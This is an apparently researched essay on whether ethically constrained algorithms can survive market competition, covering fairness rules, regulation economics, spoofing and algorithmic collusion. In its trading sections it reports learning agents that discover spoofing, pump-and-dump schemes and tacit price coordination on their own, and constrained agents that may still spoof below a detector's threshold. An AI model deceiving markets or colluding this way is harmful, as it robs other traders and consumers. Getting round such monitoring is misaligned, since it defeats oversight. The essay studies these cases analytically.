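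A thought experiment in Frank's *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy* shows why honesty might pay even when nobody is watching. You lose an envelope containing $10,000 in cash, with your name and address on it. Most people can name someone outside their family who they feel certain would return it, although they have never seen that person face such a test. If people can judge character this well, honest people will get jobs that require trust, and those jobs may pay more than they could have gained by cheating.

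Frank thinks the most important benefit for firms is probably recruitment, because most people would like to leave work feeling that they have done some good, or at least no harm. The dishonest refund program in the previous section saved each shop £80,000 a year. A shop without the program could recover that sum if 16 employees each accepted £5,000 less to work there. A shop that runs on software and has two employees could not, because each would have to accept £40,000 less.

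*Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* provides some evidence for Frank's mechanism. Companies that match their employees' gifts to charity have higher labour productivity than other companies and are more likely to appear in a ranking of the 100 best companies to work for. But matching gifts is very different from giving up a profitable trading or pricing strategy, so this evidence doesn't show that the mechanism can offset the cost of an expensive constraint.

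### Customers who object to the price

Customers can also make an unconstrained algorithm less profitable by refusing to buy. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2020) cites a Canadian survey in which 82 per cent of 107 respondents thought it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, but 79 per cent of 101 respondents accepted a grocer's price rise that passed on a higher wholesale cost.

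Some customers act on such judgements. A survey of 40 American consumers asked about a 25-cent charge for using a cash machine. Of those who thought the charge unfair, 52 per cent said they were likely to switch banks, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The sample was tiny, and people who say they are likely to switch may not do so.

Eyster and colleagues built a model in which people enjoy a product less if they think the seller's markup, the ratio of price to cost, is too high. Customers can't see the cost, so they guess it from the price, and they adjust their guesses too little when the price changes. Suppose a shop buys an item for £5 and sells it for £10, a markup of 2. If its cost rises to £6 and its price to £12, the markup is still 2. But customers who think the cost has risen only to £5.50 see a markup of about 2.2 and buy less. A shop that anticipates this keeps its markup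 lower than it otherwise would and raises its price by less than £2.

This restrains greedy pricing, but it doesn't reliably reward fair pricing. A fair algorithm that passes on a cost increase can lose customers, while an unfair one that leaves its price unchanged when its cost falls may keep them. In another of the Canadian surveys, only 47 per cent of respondents objected to a table maker that did this. The pricing model also has only one seller, so it can't show whether customers would move from an unfair seller to a fair one.

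### Laboratory markets for a harmless product

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up laboratory markets where buyers could choose between a product that harmed a bystander and a costlier one that didn't. Bartling and Weber (2013) describe the Swiss part of the research in a working paper with the same title.

Each basic market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, and lasted 24 rounds. Sellers chose whether to offer a harmful or a harmless product and set a price, and buyers then took turns choosing from the remaining offers. Either product was worth 50 points to a buyer. The harmful one cost nothing to make, but each sale took 60 points from a bystander. The harmless one cost 10 points to make. If everyone had cared only about money, buyers would have bought only the harmful product, at a price of about zero.

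The harmless product made up 44 per cent of sales, and its share stayed fairly stable after the first few rounds. In a separate test with the same payoffs but no sellers or market language, people chose the harmless option 54 per cent of the time. The market may therefore have weakened people's concern for the bystanders, but it didn't remove it.

Bartling and Weber also varied the market:

| Market | Harmless product's share of sales |
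|---|---|
| Six sellers, buyers see the product type | 44% |
| Eight sellers, buyers see the product type | 54% |
| Six sellers, buyers can look up the type for free | about 40% |
| Six sellers, buyers can look up the type for 1 point | about 40% |

None of the differences from the basic market is statistically significant. Adding sellers lowered prices but did not reduce responsible trade, as Dewatripont and Tirole would expect where prices can change.

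The result seems fairly robust, although it depends on social norms. FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, which Bartling and other researchers published in 2019. Bartling and colleagues found more harmful production when they ran the experiment in China. Bartling said in a University of Zurich interview that the share of harmless products in China rose to nearly 50 per cent in a later experiment, where participants could first discuss what was acceptable. Bartling, Valero and Weber found that buyers with higher incomes buy more responsibly, as Shleifer's argument about economic growth predicts.

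Responsible sellers still earned about 5 points less per sale in the last six rounds of the basic market, because the harmless product sold for an average of 4.8 points more than the harmful one but cost 10 points more to make. They could afford this indefinitely because everyone began each round with a fresh 100 points, and the experimenters paid participants for a single round chosen at random. No seller could go bankrupt, reinvest or buy out a rival. The experiment shows that demand for responsible products can last, but it doesn't test whether their sellers would survive market selection.

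### When buyers cannot see what the algorithm does

In the laboratory, buyers could click a button to find out for certain whether a product was harmful. They did so 73 per cent of the time when it was free and 42 per cent of the time when it cost 1 point. Those who didn't look nearly always bought the harmful product.

Customers of a real algorithm usually have no such button. Someone who sees a job advertisement can't tell whether it reached men and women equally, and an investor can't easily tell whether a fund's returns came from spoofing. If buyers can't distinguish the two products, a seller of the harmful one can charge the same premium, and the responsible seller loses any advantage. In the second half of the basic Swiss experiment, 26 per cent of sellers always offered the harmless product, but buyers in that market could recognise it and pay more.

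Dewatripont and Tirole consider buyers who care about a supplier's conduct but can't observe it. Demand then doesn't respond to conduct, so ethical standards depend on how much the owner, workers and investors will give up for them. With their support, a parity constraint or a ban on spoofing could last if the firm can still cover its costs. Frank's argument about recruitment applies here, because the engineers who maintain an algorithm can see what it does even when customers can't. His argument about trust applies less well, because people judge a friend's character over many years, whereas a firm can replace a constrained algorithm overnight and keep its name.

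Deception is harder to restrain because the buyers it harms unknowingly reward the sellers who use it. Algorithmic coordination is also partly hidden, since customers see the high price but not the reason for it. Customers in Eyster and colleagues' model would attribute part of the high price to higher costs.

Outsiders can sometimes detect misconduct on customers' behalf. Dewatripont and Tirole cite Feddersen and Gilligan (2001), in which better-informed activists help consumers coordinate boycotts. A reputation system for AI sellers could help in a similar way if it recorded misconduct accurately. Outsiders don't always need access to the code. A newspaper compared insurance quotes using only two fictitious customers, Mohammed Smith and John Smith. The same method can reveal how a program treats refund requests, but it can't show whether a trader placed an order intending to cancel it.

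## The case that market rules decide

Shleifer expected competition to erode ethical conduct, while Becker expected it to punish prejudice. A third view is that the effect of competition on ethics depends on the market's rules, because competition rewards whatever earns the most under them. Whether a constrained algorithm survives then depends on who must follow the constraint and who can see when it is broken.

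### Limits on one firm and limits on all

Suppose every shop in the earlier refund example uses the dishonest customer-service program. The program cuts the cost of each sale from £9 to £8.20, and competition has pushed the price down to £8.50, which leaves a margin of 30p. If a shop is the only one to give up the program, it is under a unilateral constraint. It can't charge much more than £8.50, so it loses about 50p on every sale.

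Now suppose a law takes the program away from every shop. Costs rise to £9, and if competition is as strong as before, the price rises to about £9.30, so each shop again earns 30p per sale. Customers pay 80p more but receive the refunds they are owed. Because the constraint applies to every shop, it costs them nothing unless the higher price drives customers away.

A constraint is universal only if it applies to every seller in the market. If customers can buy just as easily from abroad, a national law puts domestic shops at the same disadvantage as a shop that gives up the program on its own.

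A constraint that applies to every shop also leaves each one with a reason to cheat. At £9.30, a shop that secretly reinstalls the program earns £1.10 per sale instead of 30p. If nobody enforces the law, only the shops that choose to obey it will go without the program.

### When obeying pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and resources elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about average profit, this gives a simple condition. Let G be the gain from breaking a rule, p the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, and F the penalty. Breaking the rule adds G − pF to expected profit, so obeying pays when

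p × F > G

If the gain is 100 and the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the penalty must exceed 100 ÷ 0.02, or 5,000, to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. With a fine of 1,000, ten times the gain, a firm that breaks the rule still gains 80 on average. If the authorities also confiscate the gain from firms they catch, the fine need only exceed 4,900.

Raising the chance of detection to 10 per cent would lower the necessary penalty to 1,000, but inspectors and courts cost money. Governments are therefore tempted to combine rare detection with severe punishment. Becker noted that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict. A company also can't pay more than it has. If the firm in the example is worth only 3,000, a fine of 5,000 costs its owners at most 3,000, or 60 on average, so breaking the rule is profitable.

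Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, while the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. Limited liability encourages a company's owners to take risks, because they keep the gains but escape part of the largest losses. This is a reason to spend more on detecting misconduct by algorithms instead of relying on enormous fines.

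Even a sufficient penalty may not protect honest firms from market selection. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent a year, about half of all cheating firms will still be uncaught after 34 years, and each will have had an extra 100 to reinvest every year. The penalty deters owners who calculate the odds correctly, but owners who ignore the odds, or whose algorithms leave them out, can still outgrow honest rivals for decades.

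### Buyers who cannot check

Customers can punish misconduct by leaving, but only if they notice it. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that when buyers can't judge quality, good products may disappear from the market.

In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on sale is 0.5 and buyers will pay at most 0.75. Whatever the price, buyers will pay at most three quarters of it, so no cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

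The refund example works similarly. Suppose customers would pay £1 more per item at a shop that honours refunds, and honouring them costs the shop 80p per item. If customers could recognise honest shops, an honest shop would earn an extra 20p per sale. If they can't, and half the shops are honest, they will pay every shop about 50p extra. An honest shop then spends 80p per sale on honouring refunds but receives the same 50p as a dishonest one. As honest shops give up, the extra amount customers will pay shrinks towards zero.

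Akerlof counted this loss of legitimate business among the costs of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose. He thought government intervention could sometimes benefit everyone, and that private institutions might also arise to capture the gains the market was missing. But he warned that these institutions, which tend to be large, could concentrate power. For example, a platform that certifies honest algorithms could charge high prices for certification.

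### Competition and unequal service

Three models from computer science show how market structure changes the cost of a constraint. In *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, Elzayn and Fish studied firms that buy data about separate groups of customers. More data about a group reduces a firm's errors in serving that group but not the others, and customers choose a firm by the accuracy it guarantees to their own group.

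A monopolist facing linear demand chooses an error for each group equal to

[q × data cost ÷ (group size × sensitivity to error)]^(1/(q + 1))

where q describes how slowly extra data reduces error. If q is 2, halving the error takes four times as much data. Suppose one group is four times as large as another and the two are otherwise identical. The smaller group then gets 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times the error of the larger one.

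Adding a competitor can widen this gap in error between the larger and smaller groups. When two firms divide each group's customers according to the firms' relative accuracy, the exponent becomes 1/q, and the smaller group gets twice the error of the larger one. If customers are loyal enough to treat the firms as imperfect substitutes, the gap is the same as under monopoly. Group size stops mattering only if the more accurate firm wins every customer, which Elzayn and Fish consider extremely unrealistic.

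They also examined two rules for a monopolist, both of which help the smaller group. A cap on each group's error does so without harming the larger group. If the two errors must instead be nearly equal, the monopolist complies partly by serving the larger group worse. Both rules reduce profit, but the proportion lost approaches zero as both groups grow. Because these results concern a monopolist, they don't show what happens to a firm that treats groups equally when its competitor doesn't.

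### How growth spreads out the cost of fairness

Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, modelled a marketplace where sellers produce training data about different groups and buyers pay for predictions based on it. Under the model's fairness rule, the marketplace accepts a seller's data only if each group makes up a set share of it. To solve the model, they assumed that all sellers have the same costs and that more data improves accuracy in the same way for every group and buyer.

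The rule can shut down a small market. For any set of target shares, there is some market where sellers would produce data if there were no rule but produce none under it. The group the rule was meant to help may then have less data than before. If sellers would have covered every group anyway, requiring equal shares never has this effect, but any other target might.

In a large market, the relative cost disappears. The table applies their equations to two groups. It assumes that n units of data give an accuracy of 1 − 1/n and that each unit costs 1. A group's value is the total that buyers would pay for perfect predictions about it.

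| Value of the two groups | Sellers' profit without the rule | Sellers' profit with equal shares | Proportion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 0.53 | 0 (no data produced) | 100% |
| 50 and 10 | 39.5 | 38.1 | 3.6% |
| 500 and 100 | 535.3 | 530.7 | 0.9% |

In absolute terms the rule costs more as the market grows, from 0.5 to 4.6, but revenue grows much faster.

Chaintreau and colleagues suggest that this may explain why profit-seeking "ethical" data firms have appeared only recently. But their rule binds every seller in the marketplace. If a second marketplace opened without the rule, sellers could move there, and the model doesn't show how many would.

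### Lighter limits for new firms

Some constraints apply to every firm but are stricter for large ones. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) modelled an established company and a new one that both train AI models. Each divides its training data between examples of the most useful answers and examples of the safest ones. Too many safety violations damage a company's reputation, and the established company has to meet a stricter standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Users choose the model that performs best.

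The stricter standard keeps the established company's performance error above a minimum, however much data it has. A new company can therefore overtake it with a finite amount of data, even if the established company has an infinite amount. Using a figure for how language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues found three stages. While the established company's dataset is small, the new company needs about as much data. In the middle stage, the amount the new company needs grows with the 0.75 power of the established company's dataset, so if that dataset grows tenfold, the new company needs less than six times as much as before. Beyond that stage, adding to the established company's dataset no longer increases the amount the new company needs.

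The advantage depends on the difference between the two standards and disappears if they are identical. When the established company has unlimited data, halving the performance gap that the standards create means the newcomer needs at least seven or eight times as much data.

This resembles a unilateral constraint on the established company, and the model shows how that company can lose its lead without becoming less competent. But the model doesn't cover long-run survival. A newcomer that attracts millions of users may come under the same scrutiny and lose the advantage that helped it enter the market.

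### Rules for everyone that miss their aim

Even a rule that binds every firm may not produce the intended result. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that a market can be unfair even when every firm in it uses a fair algorithm. Suppose two employers receive the same applicants, and each employer's hiring program accepts 80 per cent of the qualified applicants in each of two groups. If the programs make independent mistakes about one group, 96 per cent of its qualified members get at least one offer. If they reject the same people from the other group, only 80 per cent do. Both employers obey the rule and their constrained algorithms survive, but the groups' chances still differ.

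A weak rule can also make an AI system less safe than no rule would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one developer that builds an AI system and another that fine-tunes it. A minimum safety standard for the second developer can change the first developer's strategy, even if the second already planned to exceed the minimum, and the finished system may be less safe as a result. This can't happen if the minimum is at least as high as the level of safety the developers would have reached without regulation.

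### Raising rivals' costs

Sceptics of universal rules point out that established firms may support them for selfish reasons. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained that a dominant firm can profit from a regulation that hurts its competitors more than itself. Unlike selling below cost to bankrupt a rival, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and it can pay off even if the rival stays in business. They cite an industry-wide wage agreement that, on one economist's analysis, raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machinery.

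The strategy is profitable if the price the dominant firm can charge for its current output rises by more than its average cost. For example, a law might require every online shop to spend £20,000 a year auditing its sales algorithm. That is 2p per item for a shop that sells a million items, and £2 per item for one that sells 10,000. Some small shops may close, even if they were honest. If the price then rises by 10p, the large shop gains 8p per item, or £80,000 a year.

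However, a firm's selfish motive doesn't show that the rule is harmful. Salop and Scheffman noted that consumers may gain from a measure that increases demand, even though they pay more. An audit might have this effect if it lets buyers trust a product they previously couldn't judge, but an audit that gives them no useful information only raises the price.

Regulators can also demand less of small firms. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that stricter scrutiny of dominant companies can make a market more competitive but cause a race to the bottom on safety, because smaller companies can get away with more violations. Exempting small firms from the audit would keep honest ones in business, but it would also let dishonest ones undercut everyone else. Regulators would avoid this problem by making the audit cheaper, for instance by supplying a free standard test.

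### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answers can differ from one market to another.

- **How much does the constraint cost?** Becker's unprejudiced employers gain from theirs, and in a large data market a fairness rule may cost almost nothing.
- **Does lower profit become lower market share?** Friedman expected that it would, whereas Alchian asked only that a firm cover its costs.
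- **Can buyers tell the difference?** Frank's argument depends on people recognising honesty, which Akerlof's buyers can't do.
- **Does the rule reach every rival?** If it does, and breaking it doesn't pay, an honest firm no longer has to match the profits of cheats. Shleifer doubted that weak states could achieve this.

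## Trading algorithms that do not manipulate the market

Researchers can measure the cost of an ethical constraint by putting an honest trader and a manipulative one into copies of the same simulated exchange and comparing their profits. The difference depends heavily on who else is trading, because spoofing works only on traders who watch the order book.

### How false orders make money

Offers to buy or sell a share wait in the order book until somebody accepts them. A trader in a hurry accepts the best waiting offer instead of posting a new one. When offers to buy far outnumber offers to sell, many traders expect the price to rise and hurry to buy before it does.

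Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured how traders on Nasdaq responded to imbalances in the order book in April 2023. They called the book buy-heavy when the best-priced buy orders covered more than twice as many shares as the best-priced sell orders. Traders rushed to buy Apple shares about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was equally sell-heavy.

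A spoofer who wants to sell can make the order book buy-heavy by placing a large false order to buy. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, estimated that an offer to sell Cisco shares at the best price had a 10 per cent chance of finding a buyer within five seconds in a balanced book and an 18 per cent chance in a buy-heavy one. The spoofer risks somebody accepting the false order first, which would leave the spoofer with even more shares to sell.

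### A trader that learned to spoof

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. Byrd later found that a learning algorithm discovered spoofing by itself, and tested ways to prevent this.

His simulated market had 1,010 traders besides the learner. Five hundred placed random orders around a private valuation of the share. Another 500, the value traders, bought when the price was below their own valuation and sold when it was above. The remaining ten were fast traders that predicted price movements from the order book, so a spoofer could fool them directly. The learner's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fast traders' messages took at least 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long.

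The learner could buy immediately, post an order to buy slightly below the current price, renew that order, cancel it, sell, or do nothing. None of these actions is manipulative by itself. The learner kept a running estimate of how much profit each action would eventually bring in each situation, and usually chose the action with the highest estimate. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, measured its profit over ten more, and repeated the experiment ten times.

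To build the spoofing detector, he wrote a spoofing program by hand and recorded its orders along with everyone else's. He cut the records into 2.6 million sequences of twenty actions, about 3 per cent of which came from the spoofer, and trained a neural network to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the rest. On sequences held back for testing, the network missed one of about 17,000 cases of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

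Byrd then built the detector into training in two ways. The first, *reward shaping*, multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. If the trader gains $1,000 and the score is 0.9, the sale counts as only $100, so training does little to reinforce the actions that led to it.

In *action reranking*, the detector scores each possible action before the trader chooses. The trader normally picks an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's estimated value. Reranking replaces Q with Q × (1 − score). Suppose a spoofing action has a value of 5 and an honest one has a value of 3. Without the detector, the trader is e², or about seven, times as likely to choose spoofing. If the detector scores spoofing at 0.9 and the honest action at 0, the values become 0.5 and 3, and the trader is about twelve times as likely to choose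 the honest action.

Byrd compared these traders with a fixed honest strategy and with a learner that could not cancel orders. The table shows average daily results. The last column leaves out the order-book trader closest to the exchange, whose results Byrd reported separately.

| Trader | Profit | Detector score | Loss of each order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
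| Learner that cannot cancel | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Constrained by reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |
| Constrained by reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |

### How much profit the constraint kept

Byrd concluded that the constrained traders earned 30 to 40 per cent as much as the spoofers. They earned 35 and 32 per cent as much as the unconstrained learner in the table, but that learner posted orders for 2,500 shares, the largest size Byrd tried, and it earned more with most smaller sizes. With orders for 1,500 shares, it earned $120,997 a day, and the constrained traders earned only 17 or 18 per cent as much. With orders for 750 shares, it earned $23,644 a day, hardly more than the constrained traders.

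Comparing traders with the same order size isolates the cost of the constraint, which is about two thirds of the profit. But a competitor without the constraint would choose the most profitable size, so an honest firm should expect to face the trader that earns $120,997. Byrd reported results for the constrained traders at only one order size, and they too might have earned more at another.

### Whether the constrained traders were honest

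Byrd described the constrained traders as profitable without having learned to spoof, but the results give reasons to doubt this. The constrained traders earned about 40 times as much as the two honest traders, largely from the spoofer's victims. An order-book trader lost about one-ninth as much alongside a constrained trader as alongside the unconstrained learner, but still 50 times as much as alongside the fixed honest strategy.

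The constrained traders' detector scores were low but above zero. A score of 0.043 could mean that the trader spoofed occasionally. Spoofing in one sequence out of 18 would produce that score if each spoofing sequence scored as high as the unconstrained learner's average. The score could also mean that the trader often did something that slightly resembled spoofing.

There may also be an innocent explanation. Neither honest trader ever posted waiting orders to buy, so the constrained traders had a useful tool that the honest ones lacked. A large order unbalances the order book even if its owner is willing to have it filled. Whether such an order counts as spoofing depends on intent, which is hard to establish for an algorithm.

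If the constrained traders were honest, honest trading earned about two thirds less than spoofing. If only the two simpler traders were honest, it earned over 99 per cent less. To narrow this range, someone would need to test a trader that posts waiting orders but always leaves them open long enough for others to accept.

### Who would survive beside a spoofer

When the unconstrained learner was in the market, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day. The learner gained less than 1 per cent of this, and nearly all the rest went to the random and value traders, who weren't deceiving anyone. These totals are Byrd's averages multiplied by the number of traders of each kind.

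In this market, an honest algorithm's prospects would depend more on whether it read the order book than on the spoofing profit it gave up. A value trader lost $30 a day alongside the fixed honest strategy but gained $3,413 alongside the unconstrained learner. An order-book trader lost twelve times as much as the spoofer earned.

In a real market, the order-book traders couldn't keep taking such losses from spoofing. They would run out of money or learn to ignore the false orders, and the spoofer's profit would shrink. In Byrd's simulation, they kept trading regardless. The constrained and unconstrained learners also never competed for capital. The experiment therefore shows how much profit a learner loses by being constrained while there are still plenty of traders to fool.

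### When a learner has no reason to manipulate

Cartea and colleagues asked when manipulation would be the most profitable strategy for a *market maker*, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell. Market makers earn the *spread*, the gap between the two prices. Holding many shares is risky, so the algorithm in their model incurs a penalty that grows with its holding. It can place ordinary orders of various sizes, and none of its actions is manipulative by itself. Manipulation appears when the best strategy is to place a large order on one side of the order book and then an order on the other.

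The main condition for manipulation to be a market maker's most profitable strategy is that a sell order fills more readily in a buy-heavy order book, and a buy order in a sell-heavy one. Cartea and colleagues found that their conditions held for all six Nasdaq stocks they tested, including Apple, Amazon and Tesla. Some market makers in each stock would therefore earn the most by manipulating, and an algorithm that found the best strategy would manipulate even if its owner had never suggested it.

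A market maker that strongly dislikes holding shares won't manipulate, because somebody might accept the large order it places to mislead other traders. Narrow spreads also discourage manipulation because they reduce the gain from trading with waiting orders, and the incentive disappears as the spread approaches zero. In these cases a rule against spoofing costs the firm nothing, because its algorithm wouldn't have spoofed anyway. The same rule can therefore cost two firms in one market different amounts, depending on how much risk their owners accept.

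The cost also depends on how the rule defines manipulation. Sometimes the market maker hopes that its large order will be filled, because the order has tilted the book in a way that lets it resell the shares quickly. García Arenas classifies this as manipulation but not as spoofing, since the trader doesn't want to cancel the order. In Cartea and colleagues' Amazon example, this was the only profitable kind of manipulation. An algorithm forbidden only to spoof would therefore have lost no profit there and would still have misled other traders.

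Adding a second learning market maker doesn't necessarily remove the problem. When Cartea and colleagues trained two in the same market, the algorithms learned to coordinate, for example by taking advantage of each other's false orders. When the researchers trained them separately, the algorithms sometimes worked against each other, depending on how many shares each held at the start.

These results describe the best strategy, which a real algorithm may fail to find. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines manipulation that exploits the way trades move prices, and warns that estimation errors can severely undermine it. The paper also cites a 2020 experiment by Mizuta in which an algorithm in an artificial market discovered a pump-and-dump scheme, pushing a price up and then selling to traders who followed the trend. An unconstrained algorithm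 can therefore learn to manipulate a market, but it may earn less in practice than the theory allows.

### Trading less in order to earn more

Algorithms can also raise their profits by competing less aggressively. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies traders who know what an asset is really worth. Each wants to buy when the asset is cheap, but their buying raises the price and reduces everyone's profit.

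Suppose two funds know that an asset is worth £12 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by £1. Both pay the final price. The table applies Dou and colleagues' formulas for competing traders and for a cartel, holding this £1 effect fixed.

| Fund A buys | Fund B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 4 units | £8 | £16 | £16 |
| 3 units | 3 units | £6 | £18 | £18 |
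| 4 units | 3 units | £7 | £20 | £15 |

The first row shows ordinary competition. In the second, both funds trade less and earn more. In the third, fund A goes back to trading the competitive amount and gains at fund B's expense.

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with learning algorithms that could not communicate. Each was given the asset's current true value, but its memory held only the asset's last price and last true value. The algorithms still learned to hold back their trading, in two ways.

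When there was little random trading, the algorithms used the price to monitor one another. A large price movement meant that one of them had probably traded aggressively, and all of them then did so for a while. This made it unprofitable for any one algorithm to start trading aggressively.

When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a flaw in their learning. If an algorithm tries a large trade and loses heavily through bad luck, it lowers its estimate of how profitable large trades are and stops making them, so it never learns that they make money on average. If it had been lucky, it would have kept making large trades until further results corrected its estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and all the algorithms become too cautious, which happens to raise their joint profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial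 stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the first mechanism.

Both mechanisms made prices less accurate and trading harder for everyone else, and both weakened as the number of informed traders increased. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues found that under the first mechanism the profit came mainly from investors who ignore short-term news, and under the second mainly from those who trade at random.

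A fund that refuses to hold back has much better prospects than one that refuses to spoof. In the example, it earns £20 to its rival's £15 until the rival responds, and after that both earn £16. The refusal leaves each fund with £2 less than successful coordination would, so the honest fund doesn't fall behind its rival. It is at a disadvantage only if investors compare it with funds in other markets where coordination has survived and each fund earns £18.

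The second mechanism should also be vulnerable to a better algorithm, which would learn that large trades are profitable. Dou and colleagues think a trader is unlikely to adopt one, because its rivals would upgrade in response until hardly anyone made a profit. That argument is convincing for a fund that already shares in the joint profits, but a newcomer has no such profits to protect and might use a better algorithm to make what money it could before the others caught up.

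It's also unclear how readily such coordination would arise outside a simulation. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to reach stable behavior. At one round per second during American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train trading algorithms in simulated markets before using them, which would avoid the wait.

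In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection matters for designing constraints because algorithms that never communicate already obey a rule against secret agreements, so the rule leaves their higher profits in place.

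### Spoofers on real exchanges

In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) studied complete order records from the Korea Exchange that identified individual accounts. They found that spoofers made substantial extra profits. About half of the false orders accompanied day trading. The spoofers favoured volatile, low-priced shares in smaller companies with less transparent management.

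These profits depended on what the exchange let traders see. Under its disclosure rule at the time, orders with little chance of being filled could make demand look much stronger than it was. After the exchange changed the rule, the number of spoofing orders fell drastically. The change made spoofing less profitable, so it reduced dishonest traders' advantage over honest ones without anyone having to prove intent.

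The Korean study shows that spoofing was profitable under the old rule, but it does not show that honest traders left the market or lost capital to spoofers. The evidence that spoofing harms trading in general is stronger. In *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) compared periods before and after American regulators announced legal action, which reduced spoofing. They found that spoofing makes prices more volatile and less accurate and raises the cost of trading.

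Studies disagree about whether spoofing also widens the spread. García Arenas reports that it did on the Taiwan Futures Exchange, but research on Canadian shares found no strong sign of it. If the Taiwanese result is typical, spoofing may partly sustain itself, because wider spreads make manipulation worthwhile for more market makers. Refusing to spoof would then cost an honest firm more as more of its rivals spoofed.

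### Who pays for compliance

High-frequency firms that trade honestly lose profits and spend money complying with rules, though spoofers also bear much of the compliance expense. European rules require firms to test their trading algorithms, and American rules require the people who develop them to register as securities traders. South Korea requires high-frequency algorithmic traders to register with the exchange, which gives each an identifying code, according to the financial regulator's *SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance* (2023).

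Registration and testing requirements put honest firms at no special disadvantage, because a firm that meets them but still spoofs has to do the same paperwork. However, a small firm has fewer trades over which to spread the cost. Registration may also raise the chance of catching a spoofer by making each trader's orders easier to identify.

Controls on individual orders can reduce legitimate trading too. In a simulation in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), pre-trade checks cut one AI market maker's two-sided filled volume by about 15 per cent. A firm that adopts such controls voluntarily bears the whole cost, while the benefits of cleaner trading go partly to its competitors. If Byrd's simulation is a guide, fast firms that base their trades on the order book have the most to gain from making everyone comply, because they are the ones spoofers fool.

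### An exchange that slows traders down

IEX, an American stock exchange, has built a business on restraining fast traders. It delays incoming orders by a fraction of a millisecond, which gives the fastest firms less chance to trade at out-of-date prices before slower traders' orders can adjust. The company started in 2012 and became a national securities exchange in 2016.

In the third quarter of 2026, IEX handled 4.3 per cent of all US share trading and 8.6 per cent of trading on exchanges. During normal hours, it handled 13.5 per cent of exchange trading in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

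IEX is also growing, with its overall market share up by more than 70 per cent between 2024 and the first half of 2026. According to IEX's *Closing Time* (2026), it ranked third among exchanges in the last ten minutes of the trading day. But *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a briefing from the rival exchange Cboe, reported a noticeable decline in IEX's share in June.

IEX's decade as a national exchange is good evidence that a business can survive while limiting what its fastest customers may do. It's weaker evidence that the limit caused IEX's success, because IEX has also introduced new order types that may have attracted traders. IEX's delay also doesn't prevent spoofing, so we can't tell from IEX's record whether an honest trading algorithm would survive among spoofers.

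IEX has an advantage that an honest trading firm lacks. It adopted its delay unilaterally and competes with exchanges that have none, but the delay applies to every trader on the exchange. Slower traders can send their orders there knowing that faster ones face the same delay. A firm that gives up spoofing by itself can't assure its investors that its rivals are under the same constraint.

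## Pricing algorithms that refuse to coordinate

A firm that gives up spoofing is still exposed to rivals that spoof, whereas a seller that refuses to coordinate on price can undercut its rivals. The seller may gain market share even as its profit falls.

### How two algorithms learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market, with no prior information about it. Both used *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that, like Byrd's trader, estimates the eventual profit from each action in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action was one of 15 possible prices. With 225 possible situations, each algorithm had 3,375 estimates to learn. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and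 gradually switched to the price with the highest estimate. They couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate.

Potential buyers in this market choose between the two products or buy neither. The share who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

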